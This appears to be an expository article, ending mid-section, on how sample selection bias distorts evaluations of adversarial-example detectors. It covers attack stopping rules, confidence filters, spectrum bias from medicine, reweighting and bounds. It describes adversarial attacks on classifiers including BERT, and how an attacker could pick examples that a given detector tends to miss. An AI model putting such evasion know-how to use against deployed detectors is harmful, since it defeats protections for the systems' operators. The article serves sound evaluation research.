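# Sample selection bias in evaluating adversarial example detectors

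## Adversarial examples, detectors and how a detector is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it. In the usual example, a change to a photograph that is too faint for a person to notice switches the classifier's output from "whale" to "turtle". A detector is a separate check that gives each input a score and flags it as adversarial when the score passes a threshold, so that the operator can reject or investigate it. Researchers evaluate detectors on test sets that mix clean and attacked inputs, and they must choose which attacked inputs to include. Sample selection bias is the error that results when those attacked inputs differ systematically from the ones to which readers will apply the published result.

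Much of the early work dates from 2017, when Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten recent detectors and found that an attacker who knew about the detector could evade every one. They also ran an easier test, in which the attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the detector. Selection bias can distort even this easier test, which is the source of most of the numbers below. Detectors are usually tested on images from MNIST (small grey handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes).

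### The attacked input and the classifier's output

An adversarial example x′ is an altered version of a clean input x, called the source input, that lies close to x but gets a different label from the classifier. It is untargeted if any label other than x's label l counts as success, and targeted if the classifier must output a wrong class t that the attacker chose in advance. Three common measures of the distance between x and x′ are the number of changed pixels (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2) and the largest change to any single pixel (L∞).

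A neural classifier first computes one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits Z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Target-class confidence is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class that the attack aimed at or, if the attack was untargeted, the wrong class it reached. The logit margin is that class's logit minus the next highest logit. In this example, the margin is 1 if the first class is the wrong one. The margin is zero on the decision boundary between two classes and has no upper limit, whereas the probability levels off as it approaches 1.

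### When an attack stops

Attacks differ in how far past the classifier's decision boundary they leave the input. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is a minimal attack, designed to find the smallest change that flips the label. It treats the classifier as linear around the current point, moves the input to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label flips. Because this tends to leave the input on the boundary itself, DeepFool multiplies the final change by 1.02 to move the input across.

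In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker instead sets a maximum alteration, say 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel, and tries to make the classifier as wrong as possible within that limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and clips the result to stay within the limit, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point. None of these methods has to stop when the label changes.

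An experimenter can change an attack's stopping rule without changing the rest of the attack. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran two versions of BIM in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. BIM-A stops at the first misclassification, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. On CIFAR-10, BIM-A altered images by an average L2 distance of 0.48 and BIM-B by 2.14.

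The attack that Carlini and Wagner published a year earlier puts the stopping point under the control of a single number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for the x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term, the squared L2 distance from the source input, keeps the alteration small. Inside ℓ, the inner maximum is the largest logit among classes other than the target t. Subtracting the target's logit gives a number that is positive while another class has the highest logit and negative once t does. The constant c sets the weight of ℓ relative to the distance. If c is too small, the optimal solution leaves the label unchanged; if it is too large, the alteration is larger than necessary. The attack finds a suitable value by binary search.

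Kappa (κ) is the margin at which ℓ stops decreasing. Suppose the target's logit is 7 and its strongest rival's is 5, so the rival's logit minus the target's is −2. With κ = 0, ℓ is already at its floor of 0 and only the distance term can be reduced, so the search moves x′ back towards the boundary. With κ = 10, the floor is −10, and the search keeps widening the margin. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that any further slight change may undo an example made with κ = 0.

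Software and papers often call κ the "confidence", although it is a gap between logits and not a probability. For example, *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack library, uses this term and defines it as the margin an attempt needs to succeed. In a 2021 review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues mistakenly describe Z in this formula as the softmax function. Z stands for the logits, and a κ of 10 would make no sense with softmax outputs, which cannot exceed 1.

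Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 by default and went up to 40 to see whether examples made on one model would fool another. On MNIST, the transfer success rate rose steadily until it neared 100% at a κ of about 20, so an attacker can have good reason to want a large margin. Detector researchers later varied κ too. *ML-LOO* (2019) has separate test sets at κ = 0 and κ = 50, and a mixed one with κ drawn at random between 1 and 29.

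Target-class confidence varies a lot between attacks, even when the experimenter tries to raise it. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tuned their attacks to produce high-confidence examples, but average confidence on CIFAR-10 still varied: 73% for DeepFool, 95% for BIM and about 98% for the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. Clean images averaged 92%.

### What detectors measure

Some detectors ask how unusual an input is inside the network. Feinman and colleagues took the activations of the last hidden layer and estimated how densely training images of the predicted class surround the input there, with low density counting as suspicious. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) works with distances to neighbours instead. If rᵢ is the distance to the i-th of k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

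LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

which is large when most of the neighbours sit almost as far out as the last one, as happens in a space of many dimensions. A more recent detector, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), uses inconsistency between one hidden layer and another.

A minimal attack leaves the altered input near a decision boundary, so closeness to the boundary is a natural signal for a detector. The detectors that need the least computation flag inputs with a low top probability or a small logit margin. Feinman and colleagues added a related signal, how much the output varies when the network is run repeatedly with random units switched off. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives the margin some theoretical support. It shows that if the logits change at most L times as fast as the input, an alteration of size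 ε cannot flip a label whose margin exceeds √2·L·ε. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds a detector on this kind of bound. The detector catches almost all small L2 alterations, but the paper reports misses when the attacker has a large budget.

Other detectors change the input slightly and check whether the prediction changes. Xu and colleagues reduce the colour depth of an image or smooth it, run the classifier on the original and the altered image, and add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The score runs from 0 (no change) to 2 (full certainty in one class before and in another after). When they use several of these operations, which they call "squeezers", they keep the largest score. Kalita and Singh use six operations, including a small rotation, blur and JPEG compression.

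Finally, one can train a second classifier to tell clean inputs from adversarial ones, using the image itself or the hidden layers of the first network. This kind of detector learns from adversarial examples its designer supplies, so the choice of examples affects both training and testing. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt one that uses hidden layers. It detected 99% of examples from simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against their own attack, the best version they could train detected 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

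### From scores to a published result

Whatever signal a detector uses, it outputs a score and needs a detection threshold. Researchers usually choose the threshold using only clean inputs. Xu and colleagues chose one that no more than 5% of the clean inputs in their training half exceeded, since most real traffic is benign and frequent false alarms make a detector useless. Current practice is similar. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets a 2% false-alarm target on a clean development set.

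The test set then gives two rates. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Suppose a threshold of 0.60 meets the target on the clean inputs set aside for choosing it, and that ten new clean inputs score 0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.24, 0.31, 0.36, 0.41, 0.52 and 0.70. The results for five adversarial examples are as follows.

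| Adversarial example | Target-class confidence | Detector score | Flagged at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.95 | yes |
| B | 0.61 | 0.85 | yes |
| C | 0.93 | 0.65 | yes |
| D | 0.97 | 0.45 | no |
| E | 0.99 | 0.20 | no |

The detection rate is 3 out of 5, or 60%, and the false positive rate is 1 out of 10, or 10%. The measured false positive rate can differ from the target because the test inputs are new. For example, Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% and measured 8.33% on ImageNet.

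AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a random clean input. This equals the share of all adversarial-clean pairs in which the adversarial example gets the more suspicious score, with a tie counting as half. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses this form. Here, five adversarial examples and ten clean inputs make 50 pairs. A and B each outrank all ten clean inputs, C outranks nine, D eight, and E three with one tie. The total is 40.5 out of 50, an AUROC of 0.81.

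An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. When Kalita and Singh attacked classifiers with PGD at a budget of 2/255, treating low confidence as suspicious gave an AUROC of 0.37, because the attack pushed images so far past the decision boundary that the classifiers' confidence tended to be higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Kalita and Singh's consistency score reached 0.83 on the same task.

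Some papers also report precision, the share of alarms that are triggered by adversarial inputs. Precision depends on the mix of clean and adversarial inputs. With equal numbers of each, the detector in the example has a precision of 86%. If one input in a thousand were adversarial, the same true and false positive rates would give a precision of 0.6%.

### Same detector, same attack, different result

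A detector can be expected to do better against some attacks than others. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.880 against FGSM and 0.982 against PGD for the same detector on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. It is more of a problem when a detector's score varies between tests that use the same named attack.

Feinman and colleagues tested their combined density-and-variation detector on two versions of BIM, one that stops at the decision boundary and one that continues past it. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.81 for the first version and 0.95 for the second. On MNIST, it was 0.97 and 0.82. Their separate measurements of density and variation may explain the difference. Continuing past the boundary made low density a more reliable sign of an attack on CIFAR-10, where the share of adversarial examples with a lower density than their source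 input rose from 76% to 99%. On MNIST, that share fell from 98% to 91%, and the variation signal weakened too. More confident examples are therefore not always harder to detect.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, varied only κ. They tested the neighbour-distance detector on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, starting from 1,000 correctly classified images. The detection rate fell from 89% at κ = 0 to 40% at κ = 40, and the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.83. They retrained the detector for each κ on examples made with that κ, which should have helped it. With the related elastic-net attack, the detection rate rose from 43% at κ = 0 to 60% at κ = 10, then fell.

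In these experiments, the attack setting determined which adversarial examples existed. A rule about which examples to keep can have the same effect after the attack has finished, and it is easier to overlook. Two research groups could test the same detector with the same attack and get the five examples in the table. If one group keeps only those with a target-class confidence of at least 90% (C, D and E), it reports a detection rate of 33% and an AUROC of 0.68. If the other keeps all five, it reports 60% and 0.81. Both use a threshold of 0.60 and report a false positive rate of 10%. Their results differ because they kept different examples.

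## Define the population the detection rate should describe

The two groups in the last example reported detection rates of 33% and 60% for the same detector, and both calculated them correctly. To choose between them, a reader must first decide which attacked inputs the result should describe. These inputs are the intended population. The tested population is the set of attacked inputs that remain after the experimenter applies every inclusion rule, and it can differ greatly from the intended population.

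### From source inputs to a test set

The experimenter runs an attack on each source input and often drops the attempts that fail to fool the classifier. The experimenter may then apply a confidence filter, for example keeping only adversarial examples with a target-class confidence of at least 0.9. The remaining examples go into the test set along with clean inputs. If the attack works on 80% of 1,250 source inputs and 30% of the successes pass the filter, there are 1,000 successes and 300 of them enter the test set. A reader could take the detection rate on those 300 to describe only the 300, all 1,000 successes, all 1,250 attempts, or attacks that nobody has run yet.

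Xu and colleagues measure alarms separately on successful attacks, failed attacks and clean inputs. Unless they note otherwise, their "detection rate" refers to successful attacks. They also treat an alarm on a failed attack as useful, since it can reveal an attacker early.

Suppose the intended population is all successful attacks, and a confidence filter is the only rule used to select the test set from them.

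### What a filter does to the detection rate

Let D = 1 if the detector flags an adversarial example and 0 if it does not. Let S = 1 if the experimenter keeps the example and 0 otherwise. The detection rate over all successes is then E[D], the average of D, and the published rate is E[D | S = 1], the average over the kept examples. The product DS equals 1 only for examples that the experimenter keeps and the detector flags, so

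E[D | S = 1] = E[DS] / P(S = 1)

Subtracting E[D] from both sides gives

E[D | S = 1] − E[D] = (E[DS] − E[D]·P(S = 1)) / P(S = 1) = Cov(D, S) / P(S = 1)

The last step uses the definition of covariance and E[S] = P(S = 1). The covariance is positive if the detector flags kept examples more often than discarded ones, negative if less often, and zero if equally often. A filter therefore biases the detection rate only if keeping an example is related to detecting it. In the earlier table of five adversarial examples, the group with the 90% rule kept three, of which the detector flagged one. The covariance is 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.16, and dividing by 0.6 gives −0.27, which is the drop from 60% to 33%.

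Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived this identity for surveys and stressed that it is pure algebra, with no assumption about how the sample came about. Writing s for the kept share P(S = 1), ρ for the correlation between D and S, and σ for the standard deviation of D, one can also put it as

E[D | S = 1] − E[D] = ρ · √((1 − s)/s) · σ

This formula includes the share of examples kept but not their number. Meng illustrates the consequence with the 2016 US presidential election, where a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and being among the recorded survey responses made 2.3 million responses no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400. An experimenter can easily produce more attacked images, but a larger test set does not reduce the bias introduced by a filter. A hundred thousand high-confidence examples, for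 instance, would only give a very precise detection rate for high-confidence examples.

The same identity holds for AUROC if D is the share of clean inputs that an adversarial example outranks, because AUROC is the average of that share over adversarial examples.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the kept examples alone, as *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out for surveys. It is probably not zero, but its sign depends on the detector. *SafetyNet* (2017) reports that high-confidence adversarial examples were easier to detect, whereas the neighbour-distance detector that Lu and colleagues tested did worse as the logit margin grew.

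### Two detectors and one inclusion threshold

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 successes, and two detectors with the same false positive rate examine all of them.

| Target-class confidence | Successes | Flagged by detector A | Flagged by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 400 | 160 (40%) | 380 (95%) |
| 0.7 to just under 0.9 | 300 | 210 (70%) | 180 (60%) |
| 0.9 or above | 300 | 285 (95%) | 60 (20%) |
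| All | 1,000 | 655 (65.5%) | 620 (62%) |

Over all successful adversarial examples, A detects slightly more than B. With an inclusion threshold of 0.7, A detects 82.5% and B detects 40%. With a threshold of 0.9, A detects 95% and B detects 20%. An experimenter who kept only the examples below 0.7 would report 40% for A and 95% for B, and would recommend B.

With the threshold at 0.9, the covariance for A is 0.285 − 0.655 × 0.3 = 0.0885. Dividing by 0.3 gives a bias of 29.5 percentage points. For B, the covariance is −0.126 and the bias is −42 points. The correlations are 0.41 and −0.57, about a hundred times as large in magnitude as the correlation that biased the election surveys. Clean inputs never pass through the filter, so the false positive rates stay the same and a reader could not detect the bias from the published figures.

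The figures for all 1,000 successes also depend on the attack, because its stopping rule determines how many examples end up in each row. If low-confidence examples made up 43% of the successes instead of 40%, with the extra examples replacing high-confidence ones, B would come out ahead, 64.3% to 63.9%. "All successful attacks" therefore adequately describes an intended population only if the attack and its settings are also stated.

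### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have studied this problem, usually called spectrum bias, since 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a diagnostic test can look misleadingly good in a study with too narrow a range of patients. Sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, corresponds to a detector's detection rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate.

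In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain the mechanism. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous quantity, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes, and every measurement contains some error. Mistakes are therefore more common among people close to the cut-off, and a sample with few such people makes the test look more accurate than it is. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study that compares 40 infected hospital patients with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the study's figures, but 50% using those for the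 general population.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, deliberately produced the effect in real data. They had blood samples from 856 residents of a German county and used each sample's ability to neutralise the virus as the reference standard. They removed the 241 samples with intermediate neutralisation values, which left only clear positives and clear negatives. They fixed the exclusion rule beforehand and ran the analysis once, so they did not search for a dramatic case.

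| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, middling samples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% |
| In-house ELISA (IgG) | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |

Every test improved, by 2 to 11 points, and the two Roche tests swapped first and second place. Their confidence intervals overlap after the exclusion, so the swap could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the unequal gains, which make a filtered comparison unfair.

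Some studies of drug recognition by police officers come even closer to a confidence filter. According to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation*, one field study included only drivers whose impairment was apparent on a cursory examination. In a laboratory study, officers did worse at the lower dose of every drug tested at more than one dose, yet the researchers highlighted accuracies from doses three and six times the usual prescription.

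The effect of such choices varies. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which designs that recruit patients and healthy controls separately tended to overestimate performance threefold, and it warns of the same inflation when researchers validate AI tools this way. But *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found no material change after dropping four studies with separate control groups. The remaining five gave a pooled sensitivity of 80%, but the interval ran from 59% to 92%, so a sizeable difference could have gone undetected. The selection identity allows for both outcomes, because a lopsided sample biases the estimate only when the lopsidedness is related to the test's errors.

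Leaving out mild cases usually makes a medical test look better, because severe disease is generally easier to diagnose, but this rule does not carry over to adversarial examples. A high-confidence adversarial example resembles a severe case in that it lies far from the classifier's decision boundary. However, the detector has its own threshold and may flag the inputs that lie near that boundary. Detector B catches these "mild" cases more easily, so a filter that removes them makes it look worse.

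### Correcting for a filter by reweighting

In 1979, the economist James Heckman published a correction for selected samples that uses an estimate of each observation's chance of selection, but it applies only to linear regression. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, extended the idea to classifiers. Some learning methods, such as logistic regression, still converge on the right answer if selection depends only on the recorded features of an example. Such selection can still bias their evaluation, because a performance figure is an average over the whole population and selection changes the mix of examples. Zadrozny therefore argues that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting the training.

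The correction gives each kept example the weight P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x), where x is the set of features that determine selection. Zadrozny tested it on charity donation records, keeping low-income donors with probability 0.3 and high-income donors with probability 0.9. High-income donors gave more, so the unweighted average donation in the kept records was consistently too high. Over 1,000 random selections, the weighted averages centred on the true average of 15.62, though they varied slightly more than the unweighted ones.

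Suppose an experimenter randomly keeps 10% of the low-confidence successes, 20% of the middle group and 60% of the high-confidence ones. The test set then has 40, 60 and 180 examples. If the detection rates within the groups stay the same, the unweighted rates are 81.8% for A and 39.3% for B. Each low-confidence example stands for 10 successes, each middle one for 5 and each high-confidence one for 1⅔. With those weights, A's flagged examples add up to 160 + 210 + 285 = 655 of the 1,000 successes and B's to 620, which recovers the full rates of 65.5% and 62%. The weighted estimates are less precise, though, because one more flagged example in the low-confidence group raises the rate by one percentage point, compared with 0.17 in the high-confidence group.

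Einhauser and colleagues used the same technique for their main results. They had tested nearly everyone with a positive antibody result but only a sample of the others, so they weighted those 856 people to represent the full cohort of 4,185.

Reweighting requires two conditions. First, within each group, the experimenter must keep examples for reasons unrelated to detection. If the experimenter also discards visibly distorted images, and the detector is good at catching those, weights for confidence don't correct that part of the bias. Second, every group must have some chance of selection. A hard inclusion threshold of 0.9 gives everything below it a probability of zero, so the formula would divide by zero. In that case, 300 high-confidence examples contain no evidence about how often the detector catches low-confidence ones. An analyst could fit a curve to the detection rate above 0.9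 and extend it downwards, but the assumed shape of the curve would then determine the answer.

### Bounds when some groups are missing

Even then, the data rule out some values. Let s be the kept share, r the detection rate on the kept examples and u the unknown rate on the discarded ones. The full rate is s·r + (1 − s)·u. Since u lies between 0 and 1, the full rate must lie between

s·r and s·r + (1 − s)

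*Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1989) introduced bounds of this kind. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) restates them for customer ratings and derives them with linear programming. The bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower interval is valid without further assumptions. Their width is 1 − s, the share discarded, so it shrinks only when a smaller share of outcomes is missing. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) emphasises that more data of the same kind do not reduce it.

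With an inclusion threshold of 0.9, the experimenter keeps 30% of the successes (s = 0.3). Detector A's 95% on the kept examples is then compatible with a full rate anywhere from 28.5% to 98.5%, and B's 20% with anything from 6% to 76%. These ranges overlap, so A's 75-point lead on the kept examples cannot establish which detector is better overall. A lead of g on the kept examples can establish this only if s·g exceeds 1 − s. For g = 0.75, the experimenter would have to keep more than 57% of the successes.

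Readers who take the published 95% as the rate for all successes assume, usually without noticing, that u equals r. In statistical terms, they assume that the outcomes are missing at random. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes how this assumption yields a single number but may greatly reduce credibility. For detector A, it produces an error of 29.5 points.

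An option between reporting a single number and reporting the full interval is to calculate how bad the results on the discarded examples would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of AI diagnosis of rare diseases, reports such breakdown points. The share of contaminated data was unknown, and the standard bounds were vacuous when that share was unrestricted. The study gave a sensitivity range for accuracy of 5.2% to 24.4% and stated which conclusions failed at the strict end. In our example, the claim that A catches at least half of all successes holds unless A catches fewer than 31% of the discarded ones. The claim that A beats B holds unless B leads by more than 32 points on the discarded ones. B leads by 27 points there, so the claim is narrowly true. If a paper does not say how many examples its filter removed, readers cannot do even this calculation,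 because s is unknown.

In other work from 2026, Chen and colleagues narrow the bounds with an extra measurement that exists for every case, including those with a missing outcome. Once the outcome and the recorded features are known, this measurement is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing. On customer-service dialogues, measurements from a language model made the intervals about 89% narrower. Target-class confidence could not serve as this measurement on its own, because it determines which examples go missing.

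Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, bound a model's loss on the full population when the analyst can observe only some of the causes of selection in that population. They reweight for the observed causes and take the worst case over the rest. In simulated selection from a US health database, the bound held in 97% of tasks, against 82% for the next best method. The proof requires common support, meaning that every kind of case in the population has some chance of entering the sample. A hard confidence threshold breaks this condition, and Liu and colleagues warn that the bound can then be too low. The method suits looser selection, such as when several factors influence which attacked images are collected but none excludes a group entirely. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection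 models* (2026) also bounds the error from an unobserved factor that affects selection.

These techniques come from fields where researchers cannot recover the missing outcomes, such as the answers of people who declined a survey. An experimenter who discarded some adversarial examples usually still has them or can generate them again, and can run the detector on them to measure the detection rate instead of bounding it. Bounds are therefore mainly useful to readers, who have only the published figures.

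### When a filter is legitimate

Tests perform differently in different groups, so a difference in detection rates between groups is not in itself an error. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" for this reason. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve "bias" for differences that also change what a test result implies about the patient. Differences in a detector's detection rate easily meet that condition. With a false positive rate of 5%, an alarm from detector A multiplies the odds of an attack by 19 if the attacks are high-confidence examples and by 8 if they are low-confidence ones.

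A published rate is a biased estimate when an author measures it on one group and presents it as the rate for a wider one. The claim "Detector A catches 95% of adversarial examples" is wrong by 29.5 points, but it would be correct if it covered only the examples that reach a confidence of 0.9, which are 30% of this attack's successes. That narrower rate may be the one an operator needs, because some systems reject uncertain inputs before any other check. *SafetyNet*, for example, rejects an input when the classifier's second-highest confidence is too close to its highest. If an operator rejects everything below 0.9, only high-confidence examples reach the detector, and they are the right population for judging it.

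The operator must then apply the confidence rule to clean inputs too. The operator should set the detection threshold using only clean inputs that reach 0.9, and count every clean input that the rule rejects as a false alarm of the whole system. Rejection and detector A together would stop 985 of the 1,000 successes, and rejection and detector B would stop 760. These totals equal the earlier upper bounds because the system now stops every example that the filter used to discard. Whether this protection is worthwhile depends on how many clean inputs the system also rejects.

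Medical biomarker researchers call a sample that matches the eventual application an "intended-use" cohort. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* describes how tests developed on advanced cancers and healthy controls perform disappointingly in screening. It recommends intended-use cohorts and thresholds fixed in advance.

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a benchmark from another field, shows how to report a filtered result openly. It tests language models' knowledge of Taiwan and keeps only the 1,696 of 2,665 questions that at least one of seven models got wrong. The paper gives the filtering rule and the list of models. It also reports that a model outside that list scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the filtered one. Readers can therefore see that the filtered score describes hard questions and how much the filter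 changed it.

A filter can affect systems differently even when its rule is disclosed. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions whose makers wanted to remove any that a model could answer from the options alone. They filtered until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% with the question hidden. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items. Similarly, if a test set contained only examples that one existing detector misses, that detector would detect 0% by construction, and the result would show little about how hard the examples are for other detectors.

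Reweighting, bounds and narrower claims all assume that the population stays the same whichever detector the operator installs. But an attacker who knows which detector is installed can choose inputs to suit it, which changes the population. Against detector A, the attacker would stop at low-confidence adversarial examples, which A detects 40% of the time. Against detector B, the attacker would aim for high-confidence ones, which B detects 20% of the time. The two detectors would then receive different inputs, so no single set of weights could describe both populations.

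*MEAD* (2022) includes a small demonstration with simulated data and two attack objectives. A detector trained on examples from one objective was 71% accurate on clean and attacked points, but only 62% accurate when the attacker switched to the other objective. Training on both gave 79.8% accuracy against one objective and 66.3% against the other, so an attacker would still have reason to prefer the latter.

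Attackers can rarely produce any example they like. Higher confidence may require a more visible alteration, and an attacker who cannot query the classifier may have little control over which group an example falls into. Detection rates by group let a reader apply whatever mix seems realistic or, for an unconstrained attacker, take the lowest rate, as worst-case scoring does. A's lowest rate is 40% and B's is 20%, although their average rates are nearly equal. Splitting the groups more finely could only lower these minimums or leave them unchanged, because each group's rate is an average over its parts, at least one of which must have a rate at or below it.

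## Choose the source inputs and count the failed attacks

Before applying a confidence filter to adversarial examples, the experimenter chooses which source inputs to attack and what to do with the attacks that fail. These choices also shape the tested population.

### Correctly classified source inputs

Most experimenters attack only inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Xu and colleagues make this part of their definition of an adversarial example. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, write the definition as F*(x) = F(x) ≠ F(x′), where F is the classifier and F* gives the true label. Without this rule, the classifier's ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Xu and colleagues used mislabels about 5% of clean images, so an attack that changed nothing would succeed about 5% of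 the time.

The rule removes the source inputs that are hardest for the classifier. With one accurate classifier the loss is small, about 8% of film reviews and 6% of news headlines in Yoo and colleagues' experiments with the language model BERT. The loss grows when several classifiers must all be right. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) wanted to attack seven classifiers with the same images, so they kept only the 19,025 ImageNet validation images (38%) that all seven labelled correctly. The alternative is to give each classifier its own set of correctly labelled images, but then a difference between two classifiers' results may come from the images.

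The rule should not extend to the clean inputs in the test set. A detector in use also receives clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and many of these lie near a decision boundary, where some detectors often flag clean inputs. Suppose a classifier is right about 92% of clean inputs, and the detector flags 4% of those and 40% of the rest. The false positive rate is then 0.92 × 4% + 0.08 × 40% = 6.9%. An experimenter who tests only correctly classified clean inputs would report 4%. If the experimenter also sets the detection threshold on those inputs, the detector will exceed its target false positive rate in use.

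### Disjoint or paired clean inputs

Yoo and colleagues noticed that papers rarely discuss how to choose the clean inputs for a test set, and they describe two designs. In the disjoint design, the experimenter draws two separate samples from the test data, then takes the adversarial examples from successful attacks on the first sample and the clean inputs from the second. In the paired design, both come from the same sample, so the clean inputs include the source of each adversarial example. They also include the inputs that the classifier got wrong. According to Yoo and colleagues, Xu and colleagues used the disjoint design for images, while earlier work on text used only the paired one.

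In the disjoint design, the experimenter can choose the ratio of adversarial to clean inputs, but in the paired design, the classifier's accuracy and the attack's success rate determine it. If the classifier has accuracy a and the attack succeeds on a share q of the correctly classified inputs, n source inputs give n clean inputs and n·a·q adversarial examples.

Yoo and colleagues tested both designs with attacks that swap words for similar ones until the predicted label changes. TextFooler and PWWS are relatively unrestricted. BAE takes its replacement words from a language model, and TF-adjusted is a version of TextFooler that must keep the sentence much closer to the original. Yoo and colleagues' own detector flags texts whose hidden features are improbable given the training data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. The detector's results below are for news headlines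 classified by BERT, at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Attack | Success rate | F1, disjoint | F1, paired | AUROC, disjoint | AUROC, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 81% | 93.2% | 91.9% | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| PWWS | 57% | 89.3% | 86.2% | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| BAE | 14% | 93.7% | 69.9% | 0.969 | 0.962 |
| TF-adjusted | 5% | 95.4% | 47.4% | 0.975 | 0.966 |

Against TF-adjusted, F1 falls by half, although the detector is the same and its AUROC barely changes. Of 1,000 headlines, BERT labels 942 correctly, and the attack succeeds on about 47 of those. The detector flags 45 of the 47, but it also flags 100 of the 1,000 clean headlines. Its precision is therefore 45 out of 145, or 31%, which gives an F1 of 47%. Differences in F1 between a disjoint and a paired test set mostly reflect the success rates of the attacks.

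Yoo and colleagues also report a true positive rate, which they define as precision. The numbers are clearly detection rates, though, because they hardly change with the class ratio (98.2% and 96.6% against TF-adjusted).

Pairing also reduces the bias that arises when an attack succeeds more often on some kinds of input than others. Suppose an attack works mainly on long reviews, which offer more words to replace. In a disjoint test set, the adversarial side then has more long reviews than the clean side, so a detector that merely reacts to length can score above chance. A paired set contains the source of each adversarial example, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the clean side also includes the short reviews on which the attack failed. To rule it out, the experimenter can calculate a second AUROC using only the clean inputs on which the attack succeeded. An experimenter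 who resamples a paired set to compute confidence intervals should draw whole pairs, because 500 pairs come from 500 independent sources, not 1,000.

### Easy and hard source images

Even among correctly classified inputs, some are far easier to attack than others. Ozbulak and colleagues measured this by testing whether attacks transferred from one classifier to another. They attacked all 19,025 images with three methods and tested the results on all 42 ordered pairs of their seven classifiers.

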